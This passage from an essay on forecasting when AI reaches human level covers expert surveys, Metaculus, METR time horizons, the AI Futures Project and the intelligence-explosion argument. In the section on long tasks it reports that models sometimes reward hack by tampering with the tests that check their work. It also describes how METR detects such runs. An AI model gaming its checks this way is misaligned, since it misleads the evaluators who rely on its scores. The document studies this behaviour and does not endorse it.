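The newest round is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The expected wait for HLMI had shrunk from 45 years in 2016 to 18, which puts its arrival in 2042. Respondents answered at the end of 2024 and had seen none of the models of 2025 and 2026, so 2042 is better read as the view at that time than as the current one.

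### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent asked a timing question gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's pairs, averages the curves, and publishes the year in which the average reaches 50%.

Suppose a respondent sees a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. The fitted curve comes from the gamma family, whose members start at zero, rise, and level off toward 100%. Two numbers determine each one, its shape and how far it stretches over time. For this respondent, a good choice makes the probability of arrival around year *t* proportional to

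√*t* × e^(−*t*/16.9).

Cumulatively, this gives 10% by year 5, 50% by year 20 and 88% by year 50. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters and usually can't pass through all three points, so the fitting procedure minimizes the squared errors in the probabilities. The curve also gives probabilities for years the respondent never mentioned, such as 24% by year 10 and 81% by year 40.

A second respondent might expect everything to take four times as long, with a 10% chance within 20 years, 50% within 80 and 90% within 200. After 20 years the first respondent's curve is at 50% and the second's is at 10%, so the average is 30%. After 37 years they are at 78% and 22%, and the average reaches 50%. A survey of these two people would therefore publish a date 37 years away, which neither of them gave and which is well short of 50 years, the midpoint between their medians. The average doesn't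 reach 90% until about year 157, because by then the first curve is practically at 100% and the result depends entirely on the second.

Averaging therefore gives skeptics a strong influence on late dates, most clearly for FAOL. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answers to the FAOL question in 2016 were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. The averaged curve for the same round did not reach 50% until 2136, after 120 years. Part of that difference comes from averaging and part from a second form of the question, which produces later dates. For the 2023 round, Adamczewski calculated that the averaged FAOL curve does not reach 80% until 2843. The date is so late because some respondents gave very distant years, and their curves keep the average below 80% for centuries.

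In his reanalysis, Adamczewski combined the answers on tasks with the answers on occupations, replaced the gamma family with more flexible curves, and took the median of the respondents' probabilities for each year instead of the mean. With a median, the group's curve reaches 80% as soon as half of the respondents give 80% or more, however doubtful the others are. He recommends the dates at which this curve reaches 20% (2048) and 80% (2103). It reaches 50% in 2073. His 80% date is 740 years earlier than the 80% date for FAOL from the same survey.

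Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so the curves fitted to the AI Impacts answers cannot represent the opinion that machines may never match people. Respondents who hold that opinion can only name very late years or very low probabilities. Müller and Bostrom, by contrast, counted the people who ticked "never".

### Asking for years or for probabilities

AI Impacts asked its timing questions in two forms and randomly assigned each respondent to one. Half received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated the years, while the other half received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimated the probabilities.

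For someone with a settled opinion, the two forms are equivalent. The first respondent in the example above would answer the second form with 24%, 50% and 88%, and AI Impacts would draw almost the same curve. But Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, the people who gave years reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years (around 2040), while those who gave probabilities reached it after 34 years (around 2057). Respondents were assigned a form at random, so the two halves are very unlikely to have held different opinions beforehand, and the difference must come from the form of the question. The published date of 2047 combines both halves. The effect was in the same direction in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

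Grace and colleagues do not explain the effect. Asking for the year in which HLMI becomes 90% likely may lead respondents to more or less assume that it will arrive and decide only when. If they are asked instead for the chance that it arrives within ten years, they may find it easy to write 5% without thinking further.

This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023, but question wording does not explain the drop. AI Impacts used both forms in both rounds, and even the later of the two 2023 dates was earlier than the combined 2022 date. The drop is therefore better established than any particular date. Wording also complicates comparisons between surveys. Müller and Bostrom used only the form that asks for years, which produces earlier dates, so the harder target does not explain the whole gap between their 2040 and AI Impacts' 2061.

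### Every task or every occupation

The gap between the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) is even larger. It was 75 years in 2016, more than a century in 2022, 69 years in 2023 and 56 years in 2024, although machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

Part of the gap, though hardly most of it, may exist because only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted. Someone who allowed for wars and collapses when answering the FAOL question would name a later year even if they thought the two targets were identical.

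The size of that part is unknown because the questions also differ in other ways. Before answering the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimated a date for it. Someone who has just imagined a machine taking over such a job will probably give a later date for all jobs than someone who has only read the phrase "every task". The word "occupation" may also bring to mind responsibilities that "task" does not.

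In every published round, the respondents who thought about the last occupation to be automated were also the ones who did not receive the instruction. To separate the two effects, AI Impacts would have to give the instruction to a random half of each group. If the FAOL date were then ten years earlier among those who received it, the instruction would account for ten years of the gap between the groups' forecasts.

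A third calculation from the 2023 survey gives a result closer to the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Projecting that pace forward gives a median of 19 more years, compared with 24 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 93 for full automation of labor (FAOL). The projection ignores acceleration, which most respondents said they had seen. But it treats each area of AI separately, and the last area to reach human level could take much longer than the median one.

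Adamczewski found that other writers had reported the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) far more widely than the date for full automation of labor (FAOL), although the survey's own 2023 report gave both equal prominence. AI Impacts gave the HLMI date when it announced the 2022 results, and conceded that leaving out FAOL biased the figure. Adamczewski's pooled curve is one remedy, since it treats the two questions as two attempts to measure the same thing.

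### Who is asked and who answers

The respondents may also be the wrong people to ask. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and may know little about the economics and politics that affect the pace of research. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies, who are among the closest to the newest systems, are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. If these researchers expect faster progress than academics do, as their employers do, the published dates are somewhat too late.

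Non-response is the more common complaint. In 2023, 85% of the people who received an invitation didn't take part. A reader who commented on Grace's (2024) post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* argued that researchers without strong worries about AI may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently if they had. Like most criticism of the series, including Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the comment concerned the questions about human extinction. But the same objection could also apply to the dates, since someone who thinks human-level machines are unrealistic has little reason to spend 15 minutes predicting when they will arrive.

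Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that AI Impacts paid respondents and sent many reminders so that people without a special interest would also take part. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Few people can therefore have abandoned the survey because they disliked its contents.

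AI Impacts also looked up the background of many people who had not replied. Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate, but they were only about a tenth of the population. People with a first degree from Asia took part at 84% of the average rate. In every round they expected HLMI sooner than people with a first degree from North America, so correcting for their lower participation would move the forecast date slightly earlier.

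The *FAQ* cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. By that standard, 15% is respectable and the latest round's 10% is ordinary. But a typical response rate doesn't make the sample representative, because every large survey could be unrepresentative.

These checks are good at ruling out bias from facts that can be looked up, such as gender or education, but weaker against bias from opinion. AI Impacts' best evidence against bias from opinion is that respondents who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of extinction as the whole sample. This tests only the extinction answers, and the *FAQ* has no equivalent for the dates. Grace also recalls a tiny informal poll which suggested that perhaps a tenth of non-respondents did not take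 part because of their views. She doubts that it was so many and thinks the effect would be small in any case.

A survey's questions can also influence the answers. Müller and Bostrom openly steered their respondents by asking about research approaches first, so that they would consider what HLMI involves before estimating when it would arrive. AI Impacts tested its questions on volunteers who described their thoughts aloud as they answered, which helps to catch misunderstandings. Its main safeguard is to ask the same thing in more than one way. Different wordings produced very different answers about timing, and this alone gives the dates an uncertainty of at least a decade. Grace herself sees little reason to consider the forecasts highly reliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

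### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, repeatedly surveys the same people through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and employees of AI companies. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events. Many of the questions concern the next few years, so the institute can check the answers against what happens.

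Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the panel's experts on 71% of the forecasts. For example, the experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%. The median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI laboratories. Superforecasters' good record in geopolitics may not carry over to AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that they had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months more than AI experts had.

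### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts and earn points for accuracy. Users can revise their forecasts at any time, and the site combines them into a community forecast that gives more weight to recent entries. The dates it forecasts are therefore more current than those from a survey that takes 21 months to be published.

Points require a definite outcome, so Metaculus has to say exactly which event settles each question. One question asks when developers will announce the first "weakly general" AI. A single system must do all of the following:

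- pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a competition for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam;
- learn to explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with less than 100 hours of play.

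The question about the first "general" AI system sets a harder test. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which expert judges try to expose it, have a robot assemble a complicated model car, score highly across a broad set of academic and professional subjects, and get 90% on job-interview-level programming problems. Prediction markets, where people bet on such questions, also need definite criteria. Sarma and colleagues report that these markets' central estimates for AGI now fall in the 2030s.

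A Metaculus date is hard to compare with a survey's date for HLMI because they refer to such different events. A system could pass every test on the Metaculus list and still be a worse lawyer or manager than people are. The list also differs from other definitions of AGI. A system might do most economically valuable work as well as people, which is all that Sarma and colleagues require, but without a robot body it could not assemble the car, and the Metaculus question would stay open. Precise criteria can also delay the date for trivial reasons, because somebody has to run the tests, and a company with a commercially useful model may see no point in testing it on a video game from 1984.

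LEAP's organisers select their experts, whereas Metaculus users choose to take part, many of them presumably because AI already interests them. Metaculus has no list of invited participants, so there is no response rate to examine. However, its users lose standing on the site if they forecast badly, while respondents to AI Impacts surveys are never told about their mistakes. This incentive to forecast accurately is weak for an event years away.

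Some researchers now say that AGI already exists, if it is defined loosely enough. At the start of October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, says that 22% thought such a system existed, 24% expected one within two years and 19% within three to five. Slightly more than half thought that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the exact shares deserve little weight. But this definition covers only "a wide range" of tasks, while HLMI requires all of them, and that difference alone could explain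 why some researchers say AGI exists now when forecasts for HLMI point to mid-century.

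## Extrapolating measured progress in AI

A forecaster can measure what AI systems do, plot the results over time and extend the line, instead of asking people for dates. Most tests suit this poorly. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best systems answer nearly everything correctly and the scores stop rising. The next benchmark has harder questions and its own scale, so forecasters can't join the two sets of scores into one line. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, avoids this problem by placing easy and hard tasks on a single scale, the time a skilled person needs to finish them.

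### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, who are asked to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. The shortest tasks take a few seconds. *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), a critical post on the newsletter of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, describes one of the longest, which is to write a program that matches payments from different time zones and currencies without processing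 any twice. Experts needed almost 24 hours on average.

METR then runs the model about six times on every task, and software scores each attempt. Finally it fits a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. For a task of length *t*, the curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 16 hours and *b* is 1, the model should succeed on 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which for this model would be four hours.

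METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its results are easy to misread. A model with a 16-hour horizon usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would, so it doesn't work for 16 hours. Its chance of success also varies from one 16-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of a newcomer to the project, such as a freelancer, and an employee who knows the code well might need far less time.

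### Horizons and doubling times

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
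| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR (2026) published all but the last of these horizons in January 2026, when it introduced Time Horizon 1.1, a revised set of 228 tasks. In March it corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements, so its current figures differ somewhat. The Opus 4.6 horizon comes from Cotra's (2026) *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who built the biological-anchors model, now works at METR. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

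The estimated doubling time of the horizon depends on which years are included in the fit. A line fitted to all the leading models since 2019 gives 196 days, or about seven months. Fitting only models since 2023 gives 131 days, and fitting only those since 2024 gives 89 days. Many forecasters now use about four months.

The 89-day figure is the least secure, because it covers the shortest period and depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's older tasks, the same calculation gives 109 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 by a third or more and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which steepens the line between them. The statistician William Fithian found another reason for caution when he re-analysed the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). He reports that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI.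 A model can therefore rise from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Since GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, had a horizon of only about six minutes, some of the rapid growth since then may come from models moving through this easier range.

Still, a doubling time of seven months was clearly too slow for the most recent period. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, while the long-run trend implied less than 20. She gave a one in five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by early March she considered her forecast much too low.

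METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the update on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

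### From 16 hours to a working year

Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, roughly the best model's level and the most that METR's tasks could then measure. A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, or about seven doublings away. Seven doublings would take 20 months at 89 days each, 28 months at four months each, and 49 months at seven months each. The table repeats the calculation for other targets. The row for 80% success starts from four hours, the writer Ramez Naam's figure for Mythos Preview.

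| Target | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours), 50% success | early 2027 | spring 2027 | early 2028 |
| A working year, 50% success | late 2027 | mid-2028 | spring 2030 |
| A working year, 80% success | spring 2028 | early 2029 | mid-2031 |
| Ten working years, 50% success | autumn 2028 | summer 2029 | early 2032 |

Requiring 80% success adds two doublings, which delays the date by between six and 14 months. Requiring 99% success would delay it much further. On the example curve above, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about ten minutes. Reaching a 99% horizon of a working year would therefore take between six and seven more doublings than reaching a 50% horizon of the same length. At four months per doubling, the date would move from mid-2028 to autumn 2030. METR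 doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

Nobody knows which row, if any, corresponds to human-level machine intelligence. A model with a horizon of several days may still be unable to do many jobs whose tasks each take less than a day, because those jobs depend on colleagues, customers or knowledge built up over years. The tasks used to measure horizons also cover only software and related technical work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other domains, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands across all economically valuable work.

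In 2025 the same arithmetic supported skepticism about early dates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of an hour in February of that year, and at seven months per doubling the horizon would reach a working year after 11 doublings, in mid-2031. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) argued that METR's study, which people were citing as proof of AGI within five years, was better evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. By March 2026 the horizon had doubled four times instead of twice, which made the projected date more than a year earlier, even assuming seven months per doubling from then on.

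A straight extrapolation also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings take 21 months instead of 28, and the horizon reaches a working year in late 2027. Even infinitely many doublings would then take only 40 months in total, so the horizon would become infinite in mid-2029. An infinite horizon would mean only that longer tasks were no longer harder for the machine. METR tested a curve of this kind on the models released up to March 2025, and a constant doubling time fitted much better.

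### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, uses the time horizon in a larger model. The model's first milestone is the *automated coder*, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model projects effective compute, and the forecaster estimates how much an automated coder would require by choosing the time horizon it would need and working out how much effective compute would produce that horizon.

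*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shows how sensitive the answer is to these choices. Since the end of 2025, Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, partly because of METR's revised tasks and partly because new models had continued the fast trend. He had also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A plain extrapolation from an 80% horizon of four hours in March 2026 reaches the target in early 2031 with his old numbers and in early 2029 with his new ones. The lower target, which was a matter of judgment, accounts for about half a year of the difference. Kokotajlo's actual medians were earlier, late 2029 before the changes and mid-2028 after them, because the model also allows growth to speed up.

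By August the group had become dissatisfied with this way of setting the requirement. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether the horizon will grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises, and the answer can change the forecast enormously.

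They added two other ways to estimate the requirement. Their favorite is *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Suppose engineers now work twice as fast with AI as without it, the excess over 1 doubles every six months, and an automated coder would make them ten times as fast. The excess has to grow from 1 to 9, which takes a little over three doublings, or 19 months. If an automated coder would instead make them 20 times as fast, it would take about 25 months. Errors in the target therefore change the result fairly little, but the method needs a good estimate of current uplift, and engineers' impressions of their own speed are a weak basis for one.

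Revenue is the other new measure that forecasters extrapolate. Customers pay for work they find useful, so revenue can't rise merely because models have become better at tests. But it also depends on prices, competition and how quickly firms adopt new tools, which have little to do with whether a machine can replace an engineer.

The group's published forecasts have changed as follows:

| Update | Milestone | Forecast |
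|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo's median: end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors: probably during 2027 |

The later rows concern a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company has one when it would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The change between April and November is therefore larger than the dates alone suggest. Neither milestone amounts to HLMI, which also covers tasks that don't involve computers.

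The November forecast rests heavily on an estimate by METR, which spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was speeding up progress sooner than they had expected, and moved their forecast dates earlier, assuming nobody deliberately slows the work down. But METR's plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check how well the estimate supports a date as early as 2027. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has also expected rapid progress, thought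 some people were overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Kokotajlo is also the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in 2025, and its dates are easy to confuse with these medians. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, explain that in the scenario AI progresses from fully automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was more than two years later than in the scenario. A scenario describes one course of events in detail, and its authors can think it plausible without thinking it as likely as not to happen by the stated date. The authors' forecasts and the scenario coincided on 2027 only with the November update.

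### Few long tasks, and models that cheat

METR's measurements are least reliable for the newest models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them, so the other lengths are estimates. When a model solves most of the long tasks, little evidence remains to show where its abilities end, so the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 hours to 66 hours. At four months per doubling, going from the low end to the high end would take more than 14 months. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026), METR's David Rein calls the measurement "extremely noisy."

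In *Against the METR graph*, the journalist Nathan Witkin argues that METR timed too few people and drew them from too narrow a circle. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst on the forum LessWrong, calculates that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the trend by about five months. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks equally moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with the length of the task could change the doubling time,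 for example if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. The data needed to check this are not public.

Models also sometimes cheat through *reward hacking*, which means getting a passing score without doing the work, for instance by tampering with the test that checks their program. METR looks for such runs by hand and with language models and keyword searches, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. Because there are so few long tasks, these decisions can noticeably affect a leading model's horizon. Counting a cheated run as a success credits the model with an ability it hasn't shown, but counting it as a failure may penalize a model that could have done the task honestly.

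### Test tasks and real work

Witkin's more basic objection is that the tasks differ from real work in ways METR itself acknowledges: software can score every task, no other people or agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks carry a severe penalty for a mistake. He concludes that the graph is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

*The latest AI scaling graph* praises METR for assembling its tasks carefully but rejects measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. It dismisses a prediction that within a year AI would do a reasonable job on most messy tasks that take people more than an hour, because models had trouble finding the letter *r* in "strawberry", which a person can do in seconds. If a model can fail at that and still write a program that would take an expert a day, hours of human work are a poor guide to what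 it can do.

METR's results for GPT-5 partly support this objection. Among tasks of similar length, the model solved a third every time and failed another third every time, so human time doesn't fully capture difficulty. METR accepts that AI abilities are uneven. But a trend line only requires success to fall with task length on average, and Fithian found that it does so fairly regularly, except on tasks that take between two and 30 minutes. The horizon also kept growing for at least a year after Marcus's newsletter published the criticism, so the trend was not a fluke of the first few models. That growth doesn't settle how much a longer horizon matters outside the tests.

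Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, checked the forecasts more directly, using figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their own agents. He estimated an 80% horizon for real research work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for faulty tools and for vague or impossible instructions, and about nine minutes at Google. Horizons projected from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. A constant gap would only delay the forecast dates, since a factor of 33 is five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month pace. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

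The picture is different at 50% success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A curve of METR's form, drawn through each month's two figures, puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests. On the same curves the 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16, so the agents were improving at hard tasks faster than they were becoming reliable on easy ones. The 80% estimates are rough, however, because they are far shorter than the tasks in the data.

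If the 50% horizon on real work keeps doubling every five months, it will reach a working year in late 2030, more than two years after the mid-2028 date from METR's tests. Some of this difference may come from how task length is measured. METR counts the hours a task takes people new to a project, and Naam notes that a specialist might do the same task up to ten times faster. A single horizon for "research" also obscures wide variation between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models.

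### Chips, power and money

Extending the line also assumes that the inputs behind it will keep growing, and each of them has a limit. If the largest training run costs $1 billion and spending triples every year, the cost will pass $300 billion in a little over five years. That is about 1% of American GDP and the ceiling in Cotra's model. Long before then, developers might be unable to get enough chips or the electricity to run them. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. METR, however, is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause that acceleration. If Imas and Garicano are right, progress should slow when budgets stop growing so quickly.

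*METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, predicts a slowdown for a related reason. Developers have recently put far more computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. A company that spends 1% of its training computation this way can increase the amount fiftyfold by moving resources from other kinds of training. Once half of the total goes to reinforcement learning, most further growth requires a larger total. The post predicts that the time horizon will return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, though it still gives a median estimate of three years to AGI.

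Even forecasters who expect early dates, such as Lifland and Kokotajlo, accept some of these limits. They expect growth in both training computation and the number of human researchers to slow, which would delay their milestones unless automated research makes up for it. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that shortages of data or energy will make progress slow or plateau before 2030, but also that it could continue at the present rate or accelerate dramatically. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a major obstacle in algorithms, computation or data over the next 12 months. However, METR had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment and said it was not confident in that conclusion.

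## From matching human minds to surpassing them

Many authors expect superintelligence soon after human-level machine intelligence, because a machine that can do all the cognitive work people do can also do AI research, and any better machine it builds can do that research better still. Whether this takes months or decades depends on how much each improvement speeds up research and how much harder the next one is to find, since the easier discoveries get made first.

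### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

The British statistician I. J. Good first made this argument in 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one, and so on. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. He also thought human survival depended on building one early.

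A related argument supposes that computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers, and that machines take over the designing. After two years the machines run twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year, the two after that take six months, and so on. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, by which time the speed would be infinite. Physics rules out infinite speed, but Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, thought that human thinking was probably nowhere near the physical limits, so machines could go far beyond it before the process stopped.

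Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with explicit premises. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

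Chalmers concluded that there will be AI++, meaning machine intelligence far beyond the human level, before too long. Each step of his argument carries the qualifier "absent defeaters", which sets aside disasters and deliberate halts. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. He chose these time scales to be cautious, and thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

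For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, which suggests that engineers can do it faster. The second premise depends on how the first AI is built. If developers use a method that is easy to improve, such as machine learning, they can get AI+ by improving it. But a more exact brain emulation is only a more exact copy of the same mind, so emulation would have to help researchers find another route. The premise could be false if humans are already about as intelligent as anything can be, or if human-level intelligence happens to be the most that humans can build. Chalmers found neither idea very plausible.

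HLMI is already close to AI+, since it has to beat human workers at every task. The time between HLMI and superintelligence therefore depends mostly on the third premise, which Chalmers thought was the part of the argument most open to attack. It needs what he called the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th generation is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no machine in the series is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the starting point. Both series begin with the same 10% gain, so an early success would not show which one was under way.

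Chalmers showed that the argument works for any capacity that helps to create more of itself, such as programming ability, so it doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. Other abilities, such as doing science, would grow explosively only if they rise along with programming ability. A machine could become an extraordinary programmer without becoming equally good at running a hospital.

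### The growth model

Economists have a standard model of research that gets harder as it advances, published by Charles Jones in 1995. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI. A simplified version uses only two numbers.

Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much capability developers get from a given amount of computation. When *A* doubles, AI systems do *m* times as much research per year as before. But the next doubling takes *d* times as much research, because researchers have already made the easier improvements. If one doubling takes *T* years, the next one takes

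*T* × *d*/*m* years.

Progress accelerates if *m* is greater than *d* and slows down if *m* is smaller. If they are equal, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth.

Suppose AI does all the research, the stock of chips stays fixed, and the first doubling takes a year. Twice the efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research, so *m* is 2. The outcome then depends on *d*:

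| | *d* = 1.5 | *d* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the second doubling | 9 months | 15 months |
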